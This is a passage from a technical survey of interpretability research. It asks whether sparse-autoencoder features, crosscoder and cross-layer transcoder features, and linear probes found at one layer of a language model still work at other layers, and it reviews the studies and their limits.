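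Cosine matching also misses many causal links. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) studied triples of features: one in the stream before a layer, one in that layer's MLP output, and one in the stream afterwards. On tokens where the first two were active, the researchers removed the MLP feature's contribution and measured the effect on the third. Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, this changed the third feature by at least two of its standard deviations in 38,125 triples. In 88% of these, neither of the first two features had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the third. In Gemma-3-4B the figure was 54%, for a subset of triples already ranked as promising.

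This is a serious problem for anyone using cosines to trace where a feature comes from, but it is weaker evidence about whether features persist. When an MLP computes something new, we should expect the output to point in a different direction from the inputs, and the count includes all such computations. A feature that passes through the layer unchanged would not appear as a strong triple, because removing an MLP feature would not affect it.

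### Two SAEs at the same layer also disagree

A failed match between layers is weak evidence that a feature changed, because even two SAEs trained on the same layer often learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched encoder vectors or decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of features were shared for an MLP in Pythia-160M, and 30% for one in Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 features.

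Adding more runs increased the share of matched features only a little. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar feature in another run fired on word fragments.

The rate of matches between layers therefore needs a baseline. If 40% of features have a counterpart at the next layer, and 42% would have one in a second SAE at the same layer, then changing layers has barely lowered the match rate. The published rates can't be compared this way because the studies used different criteria and different kinds of SAE. Paulo and Belrose's main figures come from MLP outputs, not the residual stream, and from TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest features for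 each input. An older design with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the total size of the activations, gave more consistent features.

Seeds can also make layers look more alike than they are. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE Match's positive results probably depend on this, and the main feature-flow experiments also used Gemma Scope. Balagansky and colleagues got large errors when they paired features in their original order, which suggests that the seed alone did not fix where each feature ended up. If it had, feature 500 at layer 19 would resemble feature 500 at layer 20. A shared seed could still have steered neighbouring SAEs towards similar sets of features in a different order, so the experiment needs repeating with a different seed at each layer.

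The disagreement between seeds may matter less than it appears from the counts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict the next token. The unstable features have little effect individually and tend to respond to rare surface patterns. As a group, however, they lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur, so different runs find the same region of activation space and divide it up along different axes.

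All of this weakens the argument that an SAE should find the vectors the model uses from layer to layer. Where the directions an SAE finds depend on the random seed, we have no more reason to think the model uses the directions from one training run than those from another.

### How massive activations distort a dictionary

The features that seem most important can be less reproducible than random ones. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs with different seeds on the middle layers of ten models. They measured a feature's importance by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed it, and counted a feature as shared if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one from another run. In five of the models, on average, 43 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, compared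 with 19 to 27 expected for 50 random features.

They trace this to massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates. In the models they tested, these values put 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along one direction, the first principal component. A TopK SAE limits how many features are active but not how large they are, so it has many equally good ways to rebuild that direction. Suppose the vector to rebuild is (10, 0). A single feature along (1, 0) with an activation of 10 rebuilds it exactly. Two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of about 8.3, also rebuild it because their second coordinates cancel. The SAE's seed determines which solution it finds.

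The second solution also makes features look more important than they are. Removing only one of the two features leaves the other's second coordinate uncancelled, which adds an error of about 6.7 to the stream in a previously empty direction. The damage comes from breaking up an arbitrary pair, but it looks like evidence that the model relies on the removed feature. Delisle and Tan call such features "tiles". Tiles make up only about 1% of a dictionary, but they fill the top of the importance ranking in the worst-affected models.

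Two remedies support this explanation. The first is an L1 penalty, which favours the single feature because its activation of 10 is smaller than the pair's total of 16.7. In GPT-2, adding such a penalty raised the share of the top 50 features that recur from 6% to 95% and barely changed reconstruction. The second remedy removes the dominant direction before training and adds it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across the whole dictionary, however, the share stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations can explain why the top-ranked features are unstable, but not why ordinary features so often fail to reappear.

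Anyone who looks for one layer's most important features at another layer could therefore be searching for tiles, and wrongly conclude that the model discards its most important concepts. The risk varies between models. Gemma 2 had the least dominant principal components of the models tested, and 87–92% of its top features recurred, so SAE Match, which used Gemma 2, should be fairly safe from this problem. Pythia-160M, where Droste and colleagues trained TopK SAEs, was among the five worst models.

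A dominant direction can also inflate reconstruction scores. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance while missing 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. A dictionary that seems to describe a neighbouring layer almost perfectly might therefore be missing a substantial part of everything outside one very large direction.

### One dictionary for every layer

Training a single SAE on all layers avoids the need to match features across layers. Lawson and colleagues treated each layer's activation as a separate training example, so all layers shared the same encoder and decoder vectors. They expected a feature to become active at some layer for a given token and stay active at later layers.

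To measure this, they treated the layer at which a feature is active as a random variable L, giving more weight to layers where the feature is stronger. They then computed two ratios:

spread over many tokens = average Var(L | feature) / Var(L)

spread for one token = average Var(L | feature, token) / average Var(L | feature).

The first ratio is zero if every feature is active at only one layer, and close to one if each feature is spread over the layers as widely as the whole dictionary is. The second is zero if each feature is active at only one layer for any given token.

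The first ratio was between 54% and 88%, and was generally higher for larger models. The second was only about 1–10%. So a typical feature is active at many layers across a large text, but for any one token it is active in a narrow band of layers, often just one.

The second ratio, 1–10%, is less extreme than it sounds because variance grows with the square of distance. In a 12-layer model with activity spread evenly, Var(L) is about 12. If the first ratio is 70%, the average feature has a variance of about 8.3. A feature that is equally active at three adjacent layers for one token has a variance of 0.67, or 8% of that. A ratio of 1–10% is therefore compatible with features that typically last for two or three layers, but it rules out features that typically switch on early and stay on until the end.

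The bands may be narrow because the model computes the same concept at different depths in different contexts, then moves or erases it. Or the same vector may stand for different concepts at different layers, in which case its activity at many layers would reflect reuse rather than a stable meaning. The SAE could also be responsible, because it keeps only the 32 largest features for each activation. A feature can therefore drop out when others grow, even if its own projection is unchanged. A detector that reads the direction itself, without competition from other features, would be sure to keep working only in this last case.

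Changes in coordinates between layers could also explain why features are active only in narrow bands of layers. Lawson and colleagues trained a version of their SAE on the output of the tuned lens's translators and expected its features to stay active across more layers. Compared with the first version, the spread for one token increased, but the spread over many tokens fell to 37–41%, and the overall pattern stayed the same. Part of the increase is arithmetic, because both spreads are ratios and the numerator of one is the denominator of the other. The result suggests that changing coordinates are not the main reason for the narrow bands, though translators fitted to the model's final prediction correct for them imperfectly.

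### Crosscoders let the direction change

Crosscoders drop the requirement that a feature keep the same vector at every layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained one on all the residual stream layers of an 18-layer model. For feature i, with encoder vector e_i(ℓ) and decoder vector d_i(ℓ) at layer ℓ, it computes

f_i = ReLU(Σ_ℓ e_i(ℓ)·x_ℓ + c_i)

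x̂_ℓ = b_ℓ + Σ_i f_i d_i(ℓ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes

Σ_ℓ ‖x_ℓ − x̂_ℓ‖² + Σ_i f_i Σ_ℓ ‖d_i(ℓ)‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which for each feature equals its activation multiplied by the total length of its decoder vectors. If a feature contributes nothing at a layer, its decoder vector there can shrink to zero, so that layer adds nothing to the penalty.

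Lindsey and colleagues compared the crosscoder with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder achieved a much lower loss, which indicates that the layers contain a lot of redundant information. At large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss, because every feature reads from and writes to 18 layers. Its advantage was clearest in the number of active features needed to describe the whole model at once, because a concept that persists across layers needs only one crosscoder feature but a separate SAE feature at each layer.

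Most features had their longest decoder vector at one layer and shorter ones on either side. The decline was sometimes sudden but often gradual, and many features had vectors of substantial length across most or all of the model. The directions of these vectors were much more stable from layer to layer than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong. Individual features varied a great deal. One kept a steady direction across the layers where it appeared, while another persisted throughout the model but changed direction rapidly.

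A smaller experiment suggests how the drift arises. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder to read the residual stream before an MLP and rebuild both that stream and the MLP's output. Some features appeared only in the stream, some only in the output, and some in both. For those in both, the two decoder vectors tended to point in similar directions, but only weakly and with wide variation. The researchers propose that MLPs copy many features to a different direction without changing their meaning. The MLP in the lighthouse example does the same, but also erases the original.

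This drift conflicts with an older way of tracking features. In 2021 Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun fitted one dictionary to all layers. As Lindsey and colleagues explain, that approach counts a feature as the same at two layers if its direction is the same. A crosscoder counts it as the same if it is active on the same inputs. Lawson and colleagues' SAE matches features by direction. If a concept changes direction between layers, a fixed-direction dictionary needs two features for it, each active in part of the model, while a crosscoder needs only one. The narrow bands of activity and the drifting decoder vectors could therefore both reflect the same change.

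### What decoder drift says about a detector

Drift in the crosscoder's decoder vectors can overstate the loss from moving a detector to another layer. A decoder vector describes everything a feature contributes at a layer, and this can change while the old direction remains readable. In the variant of the lighthouse example where the MLP adds (0, 2) and leaves the first coordinate alone, the decoder direction turns by 45 degrees, yet the layer-10 detector works as well as before.

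A feature's direction may also drift between layers because the model computes related information from the concept, even if the concept's own direction is unchanged. Training fits a crosscoder's decoder vectors to reconstruct each layer from the feature activations, so a feature's vector at layer 20 captures whatever tends to be in the residual stream when that feature is active, after allowing for the other features. If mentions of a lighthouse make the model more likely to predict words about the sea, the lighthouse feature's vector at layer 20 may point partly towards those words.

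The encoder vectors are the relevant ones for detection, but each may detect the concept poorly by itself, because the activation f_i sums contributions from every layer. A crosscoder could take half of its evidence from layer 5 and half from layer 12. Its encoder vector for layer 12 would then be a weak detector even at layer 12, regardless of how well it worked at other layers.

### How many layers drive a crosscoder feature?

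The finding in *fmxcoders* that only one or two layers drive a typical crosscoder feature comes from a simple test. For each feature, the researchers set one layer's input to zero at a time and measured the average relative change in its activation, S_ℓ. They then defined

functional coherence = Σ_ℓ S_ℓ / max_ℓ S_ℓ.

With eight layers, this measure ranges from 1, if a single layer drives the feature, to 8, if all eight matter equally. Relative changes of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 at four layers and none at the other four would give 2. A second measure, norm coherence, uses the same formula with the lengths of the decoder vectors in place of S_ℓ.

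In a standard crosscoder for Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 out of 8, but functional coherence averaged about 2. So decoder lengths like those Lindsey and colleagues plotted don't show that a feature draws on many layers.

A concept may persist through all the layers even when functional coherence is low. If eight layers contain the same information, a crosscoder can read it from one and ignore the others without losing any of it. Low functional coherence shows how the dictionary reads the model, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the concept exists at only one or two layers.

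The researchers made two changes to encourage features to draw on more layers. First, they built the encoder and decoder vectors for all layers from a smaller set of shared components, so a feature's vectors at different layers could no longer vary independently. Second, they hid each layer's input with 5% probability during training but still required the crosscoder to rebuild every layer, so a feature that relied on one layer would fail whenever that layer was hidden. Functional coherence roughly doubled with both changes, but the shared components alone did not raise it.

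They also measured how well individual features identify labelled categories, such as a person's profession, the topic of a news article or a programming language. The scores below are averages over six tasks. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found, and a perfect score is 100.

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Shared components | Shared components and hidden layers |
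|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Both new versions beat separate SAEs on every model, but the version without hidden layers is the best detector in every row. On Pythia-410M, where the researchers report coherence, that version's features depend on about two layers, like those of a standard crosscoder. Reading more layers lowered the detection score by 5 to 9 points. The improvement in detection must come from something else, perhaps from having fewer free parameters per feature, and it does not support the idea that features spanning many layers make better detectors.

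Features that span layers seem to be more abstract. In the version for Gemma 2 2B that combined both changes, features with high functional coherence included one for US states and cities and one for verbs of advocacy, while those with the lowest responded to digits, closing brackets and other surface patterns. GPT-4o mini classified 3,319 of that version's 16,384 features as responding to a shared meaning, compared with 405 for the standard crosscoder. All these results come from one training run per version. They also cover only eight positions in the middle of each model, not the early and late layers, where other evidence suggests that coordinates change most.

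### Sorting the evidence

These studies use different definitions of "the same feature", and so they bear on different meanings of "works across layers".

| Method | What makes two features the same | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated activations (Balcells and colleagues) | They fire on the same tokens | Matched firing |
| SAE Match and feature flow | Their vectors are similar, mainly in the decoder | Stability of the directions that features write |
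| One SAE for all layers (Lawson and colleagues) | They have the same encoder vector | Unchanged transfer |
| The same SAE after tuned-lens translators | They have the same encoder vector after a map | Mapped transfer |
| Crosscoders (Lindsey and colleagues) | They have one activation for all layers | Matched firing, with decoder drift measured separately |

The evidence that directions transfer unchanged is best over short distances. From about the middle of Gemma 2 2B onwards, a layer's own decoder vectors describe the next layer as well as matched vectors do. Over longer distances, results from the all-layer SAE and the crosscoder suggest substantial change, but they don't measure how much accuracy a given direction would lose. An SAE feature can stop firing because other features outrank it, and a decoder vector can rotate while the original direction remains readable.

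The evidence on mapped transfer is thin. It comes from one experiment, which used translators built for a different purpose and measured how long features stay active rather than how well they detect a concept.

The evidence is strongest for matched firing, where a feature fires on the same inputs at different layers, since crosscoders can describe many layers with far fewer features than separate SAEs need. Matched firing is also the least useful for transferring a detector between layers, because the feature's vector can be different at every layer.

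Encoder vectors deserve more attention than they have received. Between layers 19 and 20, SAE Match worked about as well with decoder vectors alone as with both encoder and decoder vectors, but poorly with encoder vectors alone. If encoder vectors, which detect features, differ more between layers than decoder vectors do, results based on decoders make SAE features look more portable than they are. The difference might also come from how SAEs learn. An encoder vector has to detect its own feature while avoiding interference from thousands of others, and the best way to do that could change from layer to layer even if the concept does not.

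None of these experiments included the same test on a supervised probe. If the residual stream changes slowly between neighbouring layers, that helps a probe's direction persist as much as it helps an SAE feature's, so the persistence of features over a few layers isn't by itself evidence that directions found without labels generalize better.

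## What do cross-layer transcoders show about features that act at many layers?

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads the residual stream at one layer but can write at many. A crosscoder feature, by contrast, reads from and writes to every layer it covers, which makes it hard to tell where the feature detects a concept and where it has an effect. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used CLTs in *Circuit Tracing* to study how an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku produce their outputs.

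### How a CLT works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs its input vector. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output from a few active features, so it can replace the MLP. A per-layer transcoder can replace one MLP, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace all of the model's MLPs together.

Each CLT feature i belongs to one layer, k. Its activation depends on h_k, the residual stream just before that layer's MLP:

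f_i = JumpReLU(e_i·h_k),

where JumpReLU outputs zero unless the projection exceeds a learned threshold. The feature then contributes to the MLP outputs of layer k and every later layer, with a separate decoder vector d_i(ℓ) for each. The CLT's prediction for the MLP at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_i f_i d_i(ℓ), summed over all features that read at layer ℓ or earlier.

If y_ℓ is the real MLP output, training minimizes

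Σ_ℓ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_i‖ f_i).

The second term is a sparsity penalty, where d_i is all of the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants.

A CLT for a 16-layer model needs a lot of compute and memory because it has 136 decoder matrices (16 + 15 + … + 1) in addition to its 16 encoder matrices. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) trained one for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features per layer. By a formula in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that CLT has about 20 billion parameters, compared with roughly 1 billion in the model itself. Much of the public evidence on CLTs therefore comes from small models.

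### Why circuit graphs get shorter

Researchers mainly use CLTs to draw attribution graphs, which show how features activate one another and lead to a particular output. They run the model on a prompt, freeze its attention patterns and normalization, and replace the MLPs with the CLT plus a correction for its errors. The input to each feature is then a simple sum. If feature s reads at layer k and feature t reads the same token at a later layer m, the direct contribution of s to t is

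f_s × [d_s(k) + d_s(k+1) + … + d_s(m−1)]·e_t.

Attention adds further contributions, including some from other tokens.

Draye and colleagues point out that similar features often appear at several layers, which clutters the graphs that per-layer transcoders produce. In the per-layer graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the cross-layer transcoder's graph, features at layer 1 replaced the whole chain because they could supply the later MLP outputs directly. On average, cross-layer transcoders shortened the path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

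### One direction for reading, many for writing

The shorter graph shows that a feature detected at layer 1 predicts MLP outputs at much later layers. But the feature's encoder direction might not detect Copenhagen at layer 12, because training applies that direction only to the residual stream at layer 1.

In the lighthouse example, where the MLP at layer 15 moves the concept from (2, 0) to (0, 2), a CLT needs only one feature. It reads along (1, 0) at layer 10 with an activation of 2 and writes to layer 15 with the decoder vector (−1, 1). The attribution graph would contain a single lighthouse feature that affects later layers, even though its encoder direction no longer detects the concept at layer 20.

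A CLT's weights do offer a way to look for this problem. By layer m, a feature's own writing has changed the projection onto its encoder direction by

f_i × [d_i(k) + d_i(k+1) + … + d_i(m−1)]·e_i.

In the example this is 2 × (−1) = −2, which cancels the original score. In the variant where the old detector keeps working, the change is zero. A positive value means later layers strengthen the signal. This would only be a first check. Attention heads and other features also write along e_i, so one would still have to run the detector at the new layer.

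CLT training doesn't require features at neighbouring layers to correspond. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, measured how strongly each feature's decoder vector aligns with the encoder vectors of the next layer. They trained each layer's features to predict those of the next layer, and in eight models this produced closer one-to-one links than a CLT did. The gain is unsurprising because their method optimizes for something close to this measure, but it shows that features can correspond more closely than they do after ordinary CLT training.

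### How widely features write

Ameisen and colleagues found that some features write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fall somewhere in between. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured this in two public CLTs, for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Their cross-layer decoder ratio is the share of a feature's squared decoder length that belongs to later layers:

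ratio = Σ_{ℓ>k} ‖d_i(ℓ)‖² / Σ_{ℓ≥k} ‖d_i(ℓ)‖².

The ratio was generally above 0.8 for features that did not resemble any single MLP neuron. In late layers, a separate group of features had encoder vectors that closely matched a neuron's input direction, and their ratios were around 0.5. The more a feature resembled a neuron, the less it wrote to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the model and layer.

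In the 16-layer Llama model, a feature that reads at the first layer and writes equally to all 16 would have a ratio of 0.94, so 0.8 is not extreme. With a ratio of 0.8, a first-layer feature's decoder vector could still be about twice as long at its own layer as at any other. The ratio also doesn't measure direction, so a feature could write in a different direction at every layer and still have a high ratio.

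The features that write to the most layers may also not reflect the model's own computation. A real neuron writes only at its own layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in per-layer transcoders, most features that recur across random seeds are neuron-like. They also compared the Jacobian of a transcoder in Gemma 3 4B with that of the MLP it replaces, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron-like features alone gave about the same similarity, while the rest gave only about 0.05. They suggest that the cross-layer connections in CLTs may not be faithful to the model, but describe this evidence as preliminary.

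Evidence from image models suggests that the training method isn't the only reason CLT features write to many layers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) studied 12-layer CLIP models, which represent an image as many patch tokens and one summary token. CLTs could replace the MLPs in later layers, or at every layer for the summary token alone, and preserve classification accuracy. The study also split each MLP's output into contributions from different layers. Most of the output came from features at the same layer for patch tokens, but from many earlier layers for the summary token. The same CLT produced both results, so its training objective can't fully explain the difference. A few layers still mattered most, since keeping only the four highest-scoring source layers was enough to recover the original accuracy.

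The number of features that read at each layer also varies. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base with 360 active features per token. One CLT kept the ten strongest features at each layer, and another kept the 360 strongest across the whole model. The second used 12–14 features in most middle layers but an average of only 0.9 in the last layer. It left slightly less variance unexplained overall (27.07% against 27.64%), but more in each of the last nine layers, by up to 2.2 percentage points. Features that read at earlier layers can therefore predict much of what late MLPs write, although features that read at late layers still improve the prediction.

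### Does a CLT skip steps?

The main objection to CLTs is that they can merge steps that the model performs separately. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Four neurons in the first MLP compute the XORs, and one neuron in the second MLP combines them. A CLT reproduced both MLPs' outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that detected combinations of inputs and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. Per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer's output, recovered both steps.

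The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 at each of nine layers. The penalty uses the length of the concatenated vector, which is 3, whereas the lengths for nine separate features would add up to 9. The tanh function also levels off, so a strongly active feature can write to more layers with almost no increase in the penalty.

A CLT's encoder directions can work at other layers even if the CLT describes the computation wrongly, and a correct description doesn't guarantee that they will. In the XOR network, the CLT's description is wrong, but the first-layer encoder directions would give the same scores one layer later because the four inputs keep their own coordinates after the first MLP. In the lighthouse example, the encoder direction stops working even though the CLT describes the computation correctly.

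Lange and colleagues also found signs of skipped steps in language models. In GPT-2 small, their CLT often had more than three times as many active features at the first layer as at later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the output came from the first two layers, while the contribution of per-layer transcoders built up roughly evenly across layers.

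One example is the model's recall of the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. Per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no such features, and in its graph the model appeared to have simply memorized the text.

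Lange and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is not conclusive. The XOR network has only 16 possible inputs, and lookup tables may be impractical in a real model. Gemma may also have memorized the licence, in which case the intermediate steps are artifacts of the per-layer transcoders. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread gives a toy example in which a transcoder's mechanism differs from the one it imitates, so per-layer transcoders aren't a reliable standard.

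The shift towards early layers also varies between models. In Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhuo and colleagues saw unusually heavy use of features in the first few layers, but the peak was at layer 16. Lange and colleagues prefer to correct the shift by penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately, though a commenter on their LessWrong post who had tried this on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

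Ameisen and colleagues had already warned that a CLT has a different causal structure from the model. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers, which the CLT's graph could not show. They therefore test their graphs by changing features in the real model:

- The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model.
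- One layer after a change, the effects in the graph's version of the model and in the real model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the mismatch grew considerably over later layers.
- With the CLT replacing every MLP and no correction for errors, the 18-layer model's top prediction stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, which excluded easy cases.

These checks support using CLTs to trace effects over a few layers, but they give much less support to claims about a feature's influence across the whole model.

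### Tracing a probe back through CLT features

CLTs can also show where a supervised probe gets its signal. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, built attribution graphs that end at a probe's score instead of a predicted token. The probe's direction w replaces the target feature's encoder vector, so a feature's direct contribution to the score is its activation times

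[sum of d_i(ℓ) over the layers before the probe]·w.

A feature can therefore add to the probe's score by writing along w at any layer between its own and the probe's.

The method was applied to probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For toxicity in Gemma, the average score on positive examples rose most sharply at layer 22, but two features that read at the first layer accounted for most of the signal. One activates on insults about a person's intelligence, and the other on expletives and slurs. A probe at a late layer can therefore rely largely on words that the model detected at the first layer.

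Other probes used cues specific to their datasets. The most informative feature for sentiment was active on 87 of 100 prompts, with nearly the same strength for positive and negative ones, so it probably detects film reviews. One of the main features for truthfulness was active on place names, which matter in a dataset with false statements such as "The Capital of France is Berlin".

Palit and colleagues tested whether these features drive the probes by removing the ones that appeared in the probe's graph but not in the next-token graph. Gemma's average toxicity score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and its predicted token never changed. Removing the features that appeared only in the next-token graph changed the predicted token every time but lowered the toxicity score by just 0.7.

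They conclude that models represent a concept and produce a token through separable circuits. But removing the features shared by the two graphs lowered the toxicity score even more, by 66 points, and changed the token in 38% of cases. For truthfulness in Llama, where the probe read layer 1, removing the probe-only features had almost no effect.

Graphs for neighbouring layers share many features. Palit and colleagues measured overlap as the number of features in both graphs divided by the number in either. For one representative prompt per concept, the overlap was low in the early layers, then rose to about 0.9 by layers 8–12 and stayed there. Part of this rise occurs because graphs for later layers include features from more layers, so adding one more layer changes them less. If every layer adds the same number of features and none drop out, the overlap is 0.5 between the graphs for layers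 1 and 2 but 0.9 between those for layers 9 and 10. Still, an overlap of 0.9 means that most of the features behind a probe's score at one layer also matter at the next.

The overlap between the graphs is limited evidence against the idea that supervised probes rely mainly on signals peculiar to their own layer, because the graphs would also overlap if the CLT attributed too much to early features. Tracing the same probes with per-layer transcoders would help check this. Two probes can also depend on exactly the same features and still point in different directions, because what those features have written to the residual stream changes from layer to layer.

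## How well does a probe trained at one layer work at another?

A supervised probe usually keeps much of its accuracy when applied a few layers from where it was trained, but it can lose most of it when moved between a model's early and late layers. Researchers measure this by training a probe at each layer i, applying it unchanged to the activations at every layer j, and recording its performance as entry T(i, j) of a cross-layer transfer matrix.

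### How to read a transfer matrix

The diagonal entries, T(i, i), give each probe's performance at the layer where it was trained. High values near the diagonal mean that probes also work at nearby layers, and the width of this band shows how far from its training layer a probe still works. If a concept keeps roughly the same direction over many consecutive layers, the band widens into a square block, where a probe trained at any of those layers works at all the others.

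The matrix need not be symmetric. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) found that probes transferred better to later layers than to earlier ones, and that non-linear probes transferred over a wider range than linear ones. Such an asymmetry may arise because a concept is easier to read at later layers, so every probe scores higher there. Dividing the above-chance part of T(i, j) by that of T(j, j) corrects for this.

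Transfer can also be asymmetric because later layers add information without erasing what was there. In the variant of the lighthouse example where the layer-10 direction still works at layer 20, a probe trained at layer 20 may fail at layer 10. If it uses the new coordinate, (0, 1), it gives every sentence a score of zero at layer 10.

Entries off the diagonal also need a better baseline than 0.5, because a random direction can score well by luck. Suppose the class averages at the new layer differ by a vector δ, and the examples within each class have covariance Σ. If the scores along a direction w are roughly normal,

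AUROC = Φ(w·δ / √(2wᵀΣw)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a d-dimensional stream, a random w of length one gives w·δ ≈ ‖δ‖z/√d, where z is a standard normal number, and wᵀΣw ≈ tr(Σ)/d, where tr(Σ) is the total within-class variance. The dimension cancels, leaving

AUROC ≈ Φ(Sz/√2), with S = ‖δ‖/√tr(Σ).

If S is 1, about a third of random directions score above 0.76 or below 0.24, and one in twenty scores above 0.92 or below 0.08.

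*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) shows how much a random-direction baseline can matter. It moved probes to a new dataset rather than a new layer, but the same baseline applies to both kinds of transfer. The probes' AUROCs of 0.22 at layer 8 and 0.18 at layer 11 look like clear reversals, but arbitrary directions produced values just as extreme. In the main comparison, the real probe beat the random directions at only 2 of 21 layers.

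### Early and late blocks in a preference probe

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* contains one of the most complete transfer matrices. The researchers showed Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, pairs of tasks and let it choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary chat requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The researchers used the choices to estimate a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model picks more readily.

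They then fitted ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict the utilities from the residual stream at the token that ends the user's turn. They did this at 20 layers, spaced about three apart from layer 2 to layer 59. Because utilities are numbers rather than yes-or-no labels, they measured performance by the correlation r between predicted and actual utilities on new tasks, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. As with AUROC, adding a constant to every score doesn't change r.

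Native performance was already about 0.6 at layer 2. It rose smoothly to a plateau at layers 26–35, peaking at 0.825 at layer 32, then declined slowly. The probes' directions formed two groups, layers 2–17 and layers 29–59. Within the late group, every pair of directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and neighbouring pairs had at least 0.8. Directions from the early group were nearly perpendicular to those from the late group.

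The transfer matrix had a similar structure. From layer 26 onwards, a probe trained at any layer predicted utilities at any other almost as well as at its own. Probes did poorly when moved between early and late layers, in either direction. The researchers conclude that the preference vector is a single axis that stays stable across most of the network. This overstates the result a little, since the late block covers just over half of the layers, and some of its directions have a cosine of 0.5, which means they are 60 degrees apart. Such directions can still give similar predictions if the activations vary little along the components that differ.

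Transfer between the blocks may fail because the early and late probes detect different things, rather than because of a rotation. At layer 2 the model has had few layers in which to compute which task it prefers, so an early probe may mostly detect the topic. A late probe could detect something closer to the model's evaluation of the task.

Topic may also explain some of the transfer within the late block. At layer 32, the researchers removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics but much worse on topics left out of training. So several directions can predict utilities through topic, but only the first generalizes well to new topics. The matrix used tasks from the same mix as the training set, so a matrix on unseen topics would better test whether the preference signal itself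 transfers.

The stability of the late block also doesn't show that many later layers use the direction. Swapping in end-of-turn token activations from a prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order reversed the model's choice more than half of the time at layers 28–34, but almost never from layer 35 on. The probes kept working long after layer 35, so the direction may persist in the last 25 or so layers simply because nothing overwrites it. This weakens the argument that directions stay put because many layers depend on them.

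### A probe that fails in one direction

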